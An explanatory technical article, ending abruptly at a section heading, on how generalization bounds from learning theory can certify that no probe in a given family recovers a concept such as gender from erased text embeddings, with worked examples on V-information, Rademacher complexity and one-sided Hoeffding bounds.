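# Generalization bounds as guarantees that no probe in a family can recover a concept

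## What a family-wide leakage guarantee says

A generalization bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that limits the gap between a predictive model's score on a sample and its score on fresh data from the same source. Most people know these bounds as a reason to trust a model that works, but they can also support the conclusion that no model in a stated collection predicts a certain fact much better than guessing. People who remove information from a neural network need this kind of conclusion to show that the information is gone.

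A neural network that reads text turns each passage into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. A probe is a model, usually small, trained to predict a concept label (say, the author's gender) from that list alone. Concept erasure is a change to the representations meant to stop probes from predicting the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that builds a résumé screener and doesn't want a candidate's gender to affect hiring. It also mentions companies that share representations with customers and want to protect the people whose data went into them.

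Suppose an engineer has erased gender from 768-dimensional text embeddings. She trains a logistic probe to predict the author's gender. The probe takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. On 10,000 test texts, half by women and half by men, its accuracy is 50.4%. The accuracy of random guessing typically varies by about half a percentage point on a test this size, so 50.4% looks like guessing. A colleague then asks whether any other logistic probe could do better.

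The test score doesn't answer him. It is the held-out score of one probe, and there is a different logistic probe for every choice of 769 numbers. Perhaps the training run stopped too early, or the training set was too small to locate a faint signal. What the colleague wants is a statement about the whole collection, which has this form:

*With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, no probe in V has leakage above ε.*

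Here V is the fixed set of probes that the guarantee covers. Leakage is how much the best probe in V improves on guessing when it predicts the concept on the true distribution, rather than on the sample. Learning theorists call statements of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and the framework dates to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. "Approximately" refers to the tolerated error ε, and "probably" refers to δ, the allowed chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate. With δ = 0.05, an engineer who repeated the procedure on fresh samples would issue a false certificate at most one time in twenty. Each certificate is either true or false, but the engineer can't tell which from the sample.

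The guarantee has a single probability of failure, taken over the draw of the sample, for the whole claim that no probe in V can recover the concept. Separate 95% guarantees for each of a thousand probes would be much weaker, because an average of fifty could be false, and the leaky probe might be among them.

### V-information

The most familiar measure of leakage on balanced data is accuracy above 50%. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure based on log loss instead. Log loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

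Their definition starts from what they call a predictive family. Each member *f* of the family V takes a representation *x*, or the symbol ∅ for "no input", and returns a probability distribution over labels. Two quantities follow:

$$H_V(Y)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[\varnothing](y)\big],\qquad H_V(Y|X)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[x](y)\big]$$

The left one, the V-entropy, is the lowest average loss that the family can reach without the representation. The right one is the lowest average loss with it. V-information is the drop from one to the other:

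$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y|X)$$

The averages run over the true distribution, so V-information is a property of the population and a sample can only provide an estimate.

Xu and colleagues add a condition they call optional ignorance. If some probe in V can output a distribution P, then V must also contain a probe that outputs P for every input, and also when it gets no input. Most ordinary probe families satisfy this condition, since setting a probe's weights to zero leaves only the constant term.

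In a toy case, the embedding is a single binary digit *x*. Both *x* and the label *y* are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree on 80% of texts.

- If V may output any probability, the best probe without *x* outputs 0.5 and its loss is 0.693. With *x*, the best probe puts 0.8 on the matching label, for an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500. The V-information is 0.193 nats.
- If V may output only 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the best probe puts 0.6 on the matching label. Its loss is 0.592, and the V-information falls to 0.101 nats on exactly the same data.
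- If the collection holds a single probe that puts 0.99 on the matching label when it has *x* and outputs 0.5 when it doesn't, the loss with *x* is 0.929. The "V-information" comes out at −0.236, as if seeing the data had destroyed knowledge. Optional ignorance rules this collection out, because V would also have to contain the probe that outputs 0.5 for every *x*, and then the difference can't drop below zero.

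Leakage is therefore relative to a family. On balanced labels, every family that contains the constant-0.5 probe has the same V-entropy, ln 2, so widening the family can raise the leakage but not lower it. A guarantee for V also covers any smaller family within V that contains this constant probe, but it doesn't cover probes outside V.

A guarantee for one family of probes can fail completely outside that family. Suppose a representation has two binary coordinates, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is 1 exactly when the coordinates differ. The two label groups have the same average representation, (0.5, 0.5). According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Belrose and colleagues showed that equal group averages are exactly what perfect linear erasure requires. Logistic probes on these coordinates have zero V-information about the label. If the product of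 the two coordinates is added as a third input, logistic probes can predict the label perfectly, and their V-information equals the label's full entropy of 0.693 nats.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this with neural networks on three datasets from fairness research. They trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of networks, then tried to recover it with other families. The family used in training mostly failed to recover the attribute, while the others recovered more of it.

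Processing data can increase its V-information, though it can never increase Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Their example is an encrypted message, which carries as much Shannon information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. So a guarantee about linear probes on one layer of a network doesn't automatically extend to linear probes on the next layer, after the network has done more computation.

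### Why a guarantee needs a restricted family

A guarantee that covered every possible probe would be better than one limited to a family. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information equals Shannon mutual information, I(X;Y), when V contains every possible function. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the concept and the changed representation. An upper bound on I(X;Y) would limit how much any probe could recover.

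For continuous, high-dimensional representations, no sample gives a useful limit of this kind without further assumptions about the population. This is true, but some of the theorems people cite for it prove other things.

The usual reference, *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018), concerns *lower* bounds. Its theorem applies to any procedure that, whatever the population, outputs a number no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. On N ≥ 50 samples, the output of such a procedure will, with probability at least 0.96, be no larger than 2 ln N + 5 nats. That is a serious obstacle to demonstrating hundreds of bits of shared information between articles and their translations. It is irrelevant to a two-valued gender label, which can carry at most 0.693 nats, well below the ceiling of 23.4 nats for 10,000 samples.

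Their closing discussion points out that a trained model's loss is an upper bound on entropy (apart from sampling error), because a better model might exist. A lower bound would require proof that no better model exists. For erasure on balanced labels, the uncertainty about gender before seeing the text is ln 2, so each trained probe shows that leakage is at least ln 2 minus the probe's loss, again apart from sampling error. An upper bound on leakage would require a lower bound on the uncertainty that remains after seeing the text, which amounts to a proof that no stronger probe exists.

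Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, studied estimators that sort the data into bins. They converge to the truth if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of samples and the bins eventually capture all the structure in the data. If the two numbers grow in proportion, the common estimators stay biased however much data there is. If the bins outnumber the samples by a wide enough margin, no estimator of entropy converges, and Paninski notes that a similar result holds for mutual information. Cutting each of 768 coordinates once produces 2^768 bins, roughly 10^231. Merging bins until 10,000 samples suffice can only discard information, so the result would again be an estimate of a lower limit.

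Paninski also reports a theorem by Antos and Kontoyiannis that no estimator has an error rate that holds for all distributions, even on the integers. These results give some reason to doubt that a cautious upper limit is possible, but they concern the accuracy of estimates, so they don't directly rule one out.

A result from the literature on testing independence does bear on upper limits. In *BET on Independence*, Zhang (2016) proved that for any sample size and any (technically well-behaved) test, there is a strongly dependent pair of continuous variables that the test flags barely more often than it raises a false alarm. He illustrates this with a grid of ever finer crosses in the unit square. Every point lies on the grid, so the variables are far from independent, but the finer the grid, the more the points resemble a uniform scatter. In simulations with 20,000 points, many standard tests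 failed at the fourth level of refinement, although the pattern was easy to see.

Zhang's theorem is about two continuous variables, so a two-valued label needs a separate argument. A short one starts with two hypothetical populations of texts whose embeddings have the same continuous distribution.

In the *clean* population, gender is a fair coin toss unrelated to the embedding, and the mutual information is zero.

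In the *patchwork* population, 34 successive halvings divide the embedding space into 17.2 billion equally probable cells, which are grouped into 8.6 billion pairs. In each pair, one cell contains only women and the other only men, and a separate coin toss decided which. The embedding therefore determines gender completely, and the mutual information between them is ln 2.

If we draw 10,000 texts and no two fall into the same pair of cells, the labels from a randomly made patchwork behave exactly like independent coin tosses, as they do in the clean population. The chance that two texts share a pair is at most 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 divided by 8.6 billion, or 0.6%. Any rule that turns a sample into an upper limit on leakage, and is valid for every population with 95% probability, has to output at least ln 2 in 95% of draws from patchwork populations. It must therefore output at least ln 2 in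 more than 94% of draws from the clean population, where erasure is perfect. Finer cells raise that figure to 95%. A balanced two-valued label can carry at most ln 2, so the limit rules out nothing.

One-sided limits can sometimes be obtained. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, obtains lower limits by taking the smallest value of a quantity over all distributions in a confidence region around the data. Taking the largest value of the mutual information to get an upper limit runs into the same problem as before, because these regions generally contain patchworks too.

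The difficulty also eases when the representation can take only a few values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives intervals valid for any distribution on finitely many values, with a sample size that grows with the number of representations times the number of labels. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) establishes, up to logarithmic factors, how many samples are necessary and sufficient to distinguish zero mutual information from at least ε. For a two-valued label and *k* distinct representations, this is on the order of the smaller of $k^{3/4}/\varepsilon$ and $k^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$. For fixed ε and very large *k*, eight times as many representations require about four times as many samples. The requirement grows without limit as *k* increases, which is consistent with the failure in the continuous case, though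 the theorem covers only finite sets. Restricted encoders rely on the easier case of small *k*, since they can output only a small number of distinct representations.

The other solution is to restrict the probes. A probe that recovers gender from the patchwork has to store the results of billions of separate coin tosses, but a logistic probe has only 769 adjustable numbers. If V excludes probes that can memorise arbitrary patchworks, a sample can provide evidence about every probe in V.

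### Three measures of capacity

The evidence gets weaker as V gets richer, because a rich family contains some probe that fits the chance patterns in almost any sample. Learning theory has several measures of richness, or capacity, and a simple family illustrates three of them. In this example, two texts have embeddings that are single numbers, one smaller than the other, and V is the set of threshold probes, which answer +1 above some cut-off and −1 below it. Depending on the cut-off, a probe's answers for the smaller and larger number are (−1, −1), (−1, +1) or (+1, +1), but never (+1, −1).

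The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of probes is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Threshold probes can label a single point both ways but cannot produce one of the four labellings of two points, so their VC dimension is 1. Linear probes with a constant term on 768 coordinates have a VC dimension of 769.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best probe in the family correlates with random labels, on average. A fair coin toss gives each of *n* points a label of +1 or −1. We pick the probe whose answers agree best with those labels, take the average product of answer and label as its score, and then average the scores over all possible labellings. For the two texts, the best threshold probe scores 1 on three of the four labellings and 0 on the fourth, so the complexity is 0.75. It would be 0 for a family with a single probe and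 1 for a family that could produce all four labellings.

A covering number is the smallest number of probes such that every probe in V lies within a chosen distance, the tolerance, of one of them. Here, the distance between two probes is the share of texts on which they disagree. With a tolerance below one half, the threshold family needs three probes, one for each pattern of answers. With a tolerance of one half, a single probe with the pattern (−1, +1) is enough, since each of the other two patterns differs from it on one of the two texts.

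VC dimension depends only on the family, while Rademacher complexity also depends on where the data lie and the number of points. Xu and colleagues use Rademacher complexity in their PAC theorem on estimating V-information, and note that covering numbers would work similarly.

### What to fix before looking at the data

A certificate is only as good as the choices that its author made before drawing the certification sample. There are five of them.

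- The family V, down to the details that change its capacity: which inputs the probes receive, any scaling of those inputs, the kernel if there is one, and any cap on the size of the weights. An author who first tries several families and then certifies the one that failed most convincingly needs a bound that covers all the families she tried.
- The loss. Accuracy and log loss run on very different scales. A probe that is right 60% of the time, and reports 60% confidence on every text, leaks only 0.020 nats on balanced labels. A limit of 0.02 nats may sound strict to a reader who would object to 60% accuracy.
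- The data distribution: which texts, in what balance of labels, and by what sampling procedure. The standard theorems assume independent draws. They also need an erasure map that somebody fitted on other data. Linear erasure equalises the group averages on the very texts used to fit it, so on those texts linear probes fail by construction, and their failure is poor evidence about new texts.
- The tolerance ε. Many bounds produce an upper limit from the data, and the author could report whatever number comes out. Fixing ε first determines how large a sample to collect and prevents a disappointing limit from becoming the standard after the fact.
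- The confidence parameter δ, which has to cover every certificate that the author intends to rely on jointly. Twenty certificates for twenty layers, each with δ = 0.05, leave no guaranteed confidence that all twenty are true. Setting δ = 0.0025 for each layer restores 95% for the whole set, at the cost of a somewhat looser limit or a somewhat larger sample.

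## From one sample to every probe in the family

The engineer's 50.4% describes one probe, but her colleague asked about every logistic probe. An answer could involve three numbers that are easy to confuse. $L(f)$ is the average log loss of a probe *f* over the true distribution, and $\hat L(f)$ is its average log loss on a sample of *n* texts.

- The held-out score is the loss of one trained probe, $\hat f$, on texts that played no part in its training. It estimates $L(\hat f)$.
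- The target is $L(f^*)$, where $f^*$ is the probe in V with the lowest loss on the true distribution. This is the same number as $H_V(Y|X)$, so on balanced labels the leakage is $\ln 2 - L(f^*)$. Nobody knows which probe $f^*$ is.
- The training optimum is the lowest value of $\hat L(f)$ that any probe in V reaches on the certification sample itself.

A trained probe can't have a lower true loss than $f^*$, the best probe in the family, so its held-out score gives only a lower limit on leakage. The lowest training loss tends to overstate leakage, because minimisation selects the probe that best fits the sample, including its noise.

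Operations researchers have used this pair of errors for decades. In stochastic programming, a planner chooses a decision, such as where to station a fleet of trucks before the day's orders come in, so as to minimise the average cost over an uncertain future. Decisions correspond to probes and sampled futures to texts. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, proved that the best cost on a sample is, on average, no higher than the best true cost. In the notation for probes:

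$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{f\in V}\hat L(f)\Big]\;\le\; L(f^*)\;\le\; L(\hat f)$$

The left inequality holds because the minimum on every sample is at most $\hat L(f^*)$, and the average of $\hat L(f^*)$ over samples is $L(f^*)$. Mak and colleagues describe the cause as inside information, since the optimiser fits the decision to the futures in the sample.

### Why a failed probe gives no upper limit

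Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*, studied audits in which an attacker with limited means tries to extract a sensitive attribute from a model's output. They point out that a failed attack doesn't guarantee that the attribute is protected, because a stronger attacker might still succeed. Even if all the attackers are equally simple, a different one might succeed.

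Suppose that every embedding has 768 coordinates, each of them +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the rest. In population A, gender is independent of the embedding. In population B, coordinate 500 is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so logistic probes can predict gender arbitrarily well. The engineer's trained probe puts all its weight on coordinate 1. It is right about half the time in both populations, and its held-out score has the same distribution in both. Any rule that converts held-out scores into upper limits on leakage with 95% confidence has to output at least ln 2 in 95% of cases in population B. It must therefore do the same in population A, where nothing leaks. A larger test set doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise score for the same useless probe.

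Any competent training run would have found coordinate 500, but we can't tell from the held-out score alone how thoroughly the training searched V.

Learning theory limits how far a trained probe can fall short of $f^*$, and subtracting that limit from the held-out loss gives a valid lower bound on the loss of $f^*$. But this can take much more data than estimating that loss directly. *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* (Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski, 2016) shows the difference for convex problems on a Euclidean ball. The number of observations needed to estimate the optimal *value* doesn't depend on the dimension, while the number needed to find a nearly optimal *solution* can grow in proportion to it. The paper gives an example in which, with no more observations than dimensions, there is at least a 63% chance that some solution is perfect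 on the sample but misses the true optimum by a fixed amount. So a trained probe can overfit and do badly on fresh texts while its training loss is still a fair guide to what the family can achieve.

### A bound on the gap in both directions

Xu and colleagues start from training optima. They define empirical V-information, $\hat I_V$, by the same recipe as V-information but with sample averages: the lowest training loss without the representation, minus the lowest training loss with it. Their Theorem 1 bounds the distance between the two. For any δ between 0 and 0.5, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

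$$\big|I_V(X\to Y)-\hat I_V(X\to Y)\big|\;\le\;4\,\mathfrak R_n(G_V)+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of independent texts in the sample. *B* is a cap on the log probabilities: for every probe in V, every text and every label, $\ln f[x](y)$ must lie between −*B* and *B*. $G_V$ is the set of functions that take a text and its label and return $\ln f[x](y)$, with one function for each probe. $\mathfrak R_n(G_V)$ is the Rademacher complexity of that set,

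$$\mathfrak R_n(G_V)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in V}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\ln f[x_i](y_i)\right|\right]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a fair coin toss worth +1 or −1. This is the measure from the threshold example, applied to log probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The absolute value means that a strong negative correlation with the coin tosses counts as much as a positive one.

Ordinary logistic probes don't satisfy the condition on *B* because their weights can grow without limit, so a confident mistake can produce an arbitrarily large loss. The usual remedy is to cap the norms of the weight vector and the embeddings, along with the size of the constant term. If these caps keep the weighted sum plus the constant between −4 and 4, the probabilities stay between 0.018 and 0.982, and the loss on any text is at most 4.02 nats.

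The proof has to deal with every probe at once, because the probe that minimises the training loss depends on the sample. Xu and colleagues therefore look at the largest error anywhere in the family:

$$\Phi=\sup_{f\in V}\big|L(f)-\hat L(f)\big|$$

The first step is to show that Φ rarely rises far above its average. Replacing one text in the sample with another changes each probe's log probability for that text by at most 2*B*. This changes the probe's sample average, and therefore Φ, by at most 2*B*/*n*. McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded differences inequality, applies to any quantity that no single observation can change by much. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Φ exceeds its average by at most $B\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$.

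The next step, symmetrization, bounds the average of Φ. The true loss $L(f)$ is awkward to work with, so the proof replaces it with the average loss on an imaginary second sample of *n* texts. This can only increase the average we are bounding. Text *i* of the real sample and text *i* of the imaginary one come from the same distribution, so swapping them makes no difference on average. We can therefore let the coin toss $\sigma_i$ decide whether to swap. The result is a sum of loss differences with random signs. Splitting it into one sum for each sample gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, so the average of Φ is at most $2\mathfrak R_n(G_V)$.

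If every probe's training loss is within Φ of its true loss, then the lowest training loss is within Φ of the lowest true loss. This puts $H_V(Y|X)$ within $2\mathfrak R_n(G_V)+B\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ of its training counterpart. (The printed lemma has 2*B* in front of the root, but its proof gives *B*, and the theorem uses *B*.) The same argument works for $H_V(Y)$, where optional ignorance ensures that removing the input doesn't increase the complexity. Adding the two margins gives the coefficients 4 and 2*B* in the theorem, and adding the two failure probabilities gives 2δ.

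An engineer with a two-valued label can tighten this bound using the same argument. If she knows the population is balanced, $H_V(Y)$ is ln 2 and she needs only the half of the argument that concerns $H_V(Y|X)$. Xu and colleagues also allow positive log probabilities, because their probes may return a probability density, which can exceed 1. The log probability of a gender label is never positive, so changing one text moves an average by at most *B*/*n*, and the root term halves again.

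### The corollary for linear-Gaussian probes

Corollary 1.1 works the theorem out for probes that predict a number. Given a representation *x*, such a probe returns a normal distribution with mean $Wx+b$ and variance 1. Without *x*, it returns a normal distribution with mean *c*. Representations have length at most $k_x$, labels have length at most $k_y$, and the matrix formed by *W* and *b* has norm at most 1. With $M=(k_x+k_y)^2+\ln 2\pi$, the corollary states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

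$$\big|I_V-\hat I_V\big|\;\le\;\frac{M}{\sqrt{4n}}\left(1+4\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)$$

The appendix doesn't quite derive this bound. It shows that the Rademacher complexity is at most $M/\sqrt{4n}$, and the theorem multiplies the complexity by 4, so the bracket should begin with 4 instead of 1. The appendix then uses the rough estimate *B* < *M*, which gives a bracket of $4+4\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$. Its calculation supports *B* = *M*/2, which reduces the bracket to $4+2\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$.

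At δ = 0.025, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the printed bracket equals 11.9. It would be 14.9 with *B* < *M* and 9.4 with *B* = *M*/2. The two errors have opposite effects on the bound, and the printed version is correct for every δ up to about 0.32, though looser than necessary.

The calculation also depends on a few conditions that the corollary does not state. The label has to be a single number, because *M* contains the normalising constant of a one-dimensional normal distribution. The limit $k_x$ has to hold for the representation with an extra 1 appended, to account for *b*. *c* also needs the same cap as *b*, since otherwise no finite *B* exists.

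Even the corrected bound is weak. For 10,000 texts, with representations and labels of norm at most 1, the margin is 0.36 nats, while probes of this kind can extract at most 0.5 nats.

### A limit in one direction

A leakage certificate needs only one of the two directions in Theorem 1, the one that rules out the best probe being much *better* than the training optimum. If the best probe is much worse, the certificate overstates the leakage but is still true. The complexity term disappears when we prove only the direction we need.

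The identity of $f^*$ depends on the family V and on the true distribution. Both are settled before anyone draws the sample, so $f^*$ is settled too, even though nobody can name it. Its losses on the sample are therefore *n* independent numbers between 0 and *B* with mean $L(f^*)$. Hoeffding's inequality, the special case of McDiarmid's inequality for plain averages, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

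$$\hat L(f^*)\;\le\;L(f^*)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

It would be a mistake to apply Hoeffding's inequality to the trained probe in this way, because the sample had a hand in choosing it. But $f^*$ is itself a member of V, so the training optimum is at least as good as $f^*$ on the sample:

$$\min_{f\in V}\hat L(f)\;\le\;\hat L(f^*)$$

Together, the two inequalities give a lower limit on the uncertainty that remains after seeing the text,

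$$H_V(Y|X)\;\ge\;\min_{f\in V}\hat L(f)-B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

and, on balanced labels, a certificate:

$$\text{leakage}\;\le\;\ln 2-\min_{f\in V}\hat L(f)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 texts, δ = 0.05 and a cap of 4.02 nats, the last term is 0.049 nats. Some families have no single best probe, because their losses approach a lower limit that no probe reaches. The argument then uses a probe whose loss is arbitrarily close to that limit, and the result is the same. If the labels aren't balanced, ln 2 is still a valid but loose starting point, as long as V contains the constant-0.5 probe. A confidence interval for the share of women gives a tighter starting point, but the engineer has to set aside part of δ for it.

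The argument requires $f^*$ to be fixed before the certification texts are sampled. It fails if the erasure map was fitted to those texts, because the erased representations, and therefore $f^*$, then depend on the sample.

The training loss used in the formula also has to be the true minimum over V. Suppose training stops at a loss of 0.690 when the minimum on the sample is 0.650. An engineer who enters 0.690 understates the limit by 0.040 nats, and the confidence parameter doesn't cover that error. Early stopping, dropout and penalties on large weights all leave the training loss above its minimum. They help when the aim is a probe that works on new texts, but they make the certificate unsafe, so the engineer should let the probe overfit as much as the family allows.

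For logistic probes with capped weights this is feasible, because the training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Standard solvers can also report a duality gap, which is a proven limit on how much lower the loss could still go. The engineer subtracts the gap from the training loss and uses the difference. Neural networks generally have no such proven limit. Diaz and colleagues assume in their theorems that the attacker finds the minimum. In their experiment, they trained more than 500 randomly initialised networks and used the lowest loss they saw as a stand-in for the minimum.

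### Earlier versions of the step

The one-sided step is older than its application to probes. Guigues and colleagues proved a high-probability version for stochastic programs. They showed that the optimum on a sample of size *N* exceeds the true optimum by more than $\mu M_1/\sqrt N$ with probability at most $e^{-\mu^2/(4\tau)}$, where $M_1$ measures the spread of the costs, τ is about 0.557, and the analyst chooses μ within a range that grows with *N*. Their proof bounds the sampling error of only the truly optimal decision, which doesn't depend on the sample. It requires very large costs to be rare, but it doesn't require a fixed cap like *B*. The bound in the opposite direction needs an extra margin that depends on how large the set of decisions is and how much the slopes of the cost function vary.

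Diaz and colleagues applied the same step to leakage. In their setting, the released output takes one of *d* values, the labels are +1 and −1, and the attacker may use any function of the output to guess a number between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between the guess and the label, which is at most 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lowest loss on the sample exceeds the lowest true loss by no more than $2\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. They remark that *d* doesn't appear in this bound. Their bound for log loss does include *d*. Log loss has no upper limit when the attacker is unrestricted, so they obtain that bound by comparing the sample's entropy with the true entropy. If the loss is capped, the simpler argument also works for log loss, and for any family V.

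They also wanted to draw a conclusion about every possible attacker from one failed neural network. Patchwork populations make this impossible without assumptions, so their theorem assumes that, in the population, the best possible guess varies smoothly with the representation. The Barron constant measures this smoothness. The margin has a term for sampling error, plus terms that shrink as the network gets wider. They tested the theorem on a simulated one-dimensional representation with a slight leak, using 100,000 samples and a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. The resulting lower limit on the loss of *any* attacker was about 89% to 97% of the loss the network had reached in training.

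The distribution in the simulation was known, so the Barron constant could be calculated from it. An auditor who has only a sample would have to assume a value for the constant, and only that assumption excludes patchworks, whose abrupt boundaries violate the theorem's conditions.

### The version for accuracy

For accuracy, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, so *B* = 1. Let $A^*$ be the best true accuracy of any probe in V, and let $\hat A_{\max}$ be the largest share of the *n* texts that any probe in V labels correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

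$$A^*\;\le\;\hat A_{\max}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 texts and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 1.2 percentage points, but $\hat A_{\max}$ is hard to find. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) mentions the well-known result that minimising the number of training errors over linear classifiers is NP-hard in the worst case. No method can therefore do it quickly on every dataset, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Logistic training minimises log loss instead, and the accuracy of the probe it finds can be well below $\hat A_{\max}$. Entering that accuracy in the formula doesn't give a guarantee for the whole family, which requires $\hat A_{\max}$ itself or a proven upper limit on it.

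For logistic probes, we can't avoid the problem by translating a limit on log loss into a limit on accuracy. Suppose the embedding is a single number. It is +1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%, and it is −1 for 90% of men and +9 for the other 10%. Both groups average zero, so logistic probes have zero V-information about gender. Yet a logistic probe with a small positive weight assigns "woman" a probability above one half whenever the number is positive, and it classifies 90% of texts correctly. Its log loss is no better than guessing because the outliers lie so far on the wrong side that making the probe more confident adds at least as much loss on them as it removes on the majority.

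This is a serious gap in a leakage guarantee if recipients of the embeddings care about correct answers rather than calibrated probabilities. A certificate of 0 nats would be true even though a recipient could identify the gender of nine out of ten authors with a linear rule.

### Where the capacity went

The one-sided limit contains no measure of capacity and holds for a family of any size. Capacity still affects the limit indirectly, because the more chance patterns V can fit, the lower its best training loss and the higher the resulting limit on leakage.

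For accuracy we can calculate the payment exactly. Suppose that erasure is perfect and the labels are balanced, so the labels in the sample behave like coin tosses. The best probe's agreement with them then averages $\mathfrak R_n(V)$, the Rademacher complexity of the family's ±1 answers (without the absolute value, as in the threshold example). An agreement of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy and an agreement of 1 to 100%, so

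$$\mathbb E\big[\hat A_{\max}\big]=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathfrak R_n(V)$$

For threshold probes on two texts, the complexity is 0.75. Their best training accuracy therefore averages 87.5%, although no probe can beat 50% on fresh texts. If a family can label the sample in every possible way, its best probe reaches 100% training accuracy whatever the population. Similarly, Diaz and colleagues note that a two-layer network with at least twice as many hidden neurons as texts can memorise the whole sample, so its lowest training loss is zero and the bound becomes trivial.

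The two-sided argument counts capacity twice. It starts from the same training optimum, which capacity has already inflated, and then adds a margin for the family's complexity. For accuracy, this margin equals $\mathfrak R_n(V)$. If the complexity is 0.2 and erasure is perfect, the one-sided limit averages 60% plus the small sampling term, while the two-sided limit averages 80% plus the same term. Capacity therefore adds three times as much to the two-sided limit, 30 percentage points instead of 10.

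The engineer thus needs no VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or covering number to issue a valid certificate. Before collecting the texts, the engineer can still use these capacity measures to predict how far the training optimum will be distorted. They also help interpret a disappointing result. If the limit comes out at 0.1 nats, the direction of Theorem 1 that the certificate doesn't use can indicate how much of that might be overfitting and whether a larger sample could lower it.

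More data helps, at least on average. Mak and colleagues proved that the expected minimum training loss never moves further from the true minimum as the sample grows. Leaving out each of *n* + 1 texts in turn gives *n* + 1 smaller samples, and the loss on all the texts is the average of the losses on these samples. Minimising the loss on the full set requires one probe for all the smaller samples, whereas minimising it on each sample separately allows a different probe for each. The minimum on *n* + 1 texts is therefore at least as high as the average of the minima on *n* texts.

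This is also a reason to use the certification texts in one large training problem. Mak and colleagues solved many small ones, typically 30 batches of 25 observations, and built an approximate confidence interval from the average of the optima. That suited their planning problems. But linear probes on 768 coordinates can fit 500 points in general position perfectly under any labelling, so splitting 10,000 texts into 20 batches of 500 would be useless. Every batch would have a training accuracy of 100%, even if the eraser had removed every trace of gender.

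## What the family's capacity costs

With all 10,000 texts in one training problem, linear probes can't memorise everything, but they still fit some of the noise, which raises the certificate. If erasure is perfect, the size of this increase depends only on the family's Rademacher complexity.

### The floor after perfect erasure

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips that have nothing to do with the representations. If we write both the label $\sigma_i$ and the probe's answer $f(x_i)$ as +1 or −1, their product is +1 when the probe is right and −1 when it is wrong. The share of texts that the probe labels correctly is therefore

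$$\hat A(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1+\sigma_i f(x_i)}{2}=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)$$

The probe with the highest training accuracy also has the highest average product. Taking the best probe in V and averaging over labels and texts therefore turns the last sum into the definition of $\mathfrak R_n(V)$. This proves the coin-flip identity from the previous section, that the best training accuracy averages exactly $\frac12+\frac12\,\mathfrak R_n(V)$. This value is a floor for accuracy certificates because the one-sided limit is the best training accuracy plus a sampling term.

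Changing one text or label changes $\hat A_{\max}$ by at most 1/*n*, so by McDiarmid's inequality $\hat A_{\max}$ falls more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ below its average with probability at most δ. The certificate adds exactly this square-root term to the training optimum, so with δ = 0.05, an engineer whose erasure is perfect will get a limit below the floor at most one time in twenty.

If she deliberately collects 5,000 texts by women and 5,000 by men, the labels are not quite independent coin flips. A lemma in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) implies that this shifts the floor by at most 1.4 percentage points for linear probes.

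In *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011) analysed a case small enough to check by hand. Each representation is a single number, +1 or −1, and half of the sample sits at each value. A linear rule can do only four things: always answer +1, always answer −1, copy the number or reverse it. With 20 texts, the best rule picks the majority label among the ten at each value. If the labels are coin flips, heads and tails among ten differ by 2.46 on average, so the complexity is 2 × 2.46 / 20 = 0.246 and the floor is 62.3%.

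Anguita and colleagues balanced the labels at both values, so every rule was exactly 50% accurate on the sample. Their two-sided bound on a rule's error was still 74.6%, leaving out the sampling term, because it adds the whole complexity to the training result. (Reversing a rule swaps its error and its accuracy, so the same figure limits accuracy.)

### Counting labellings

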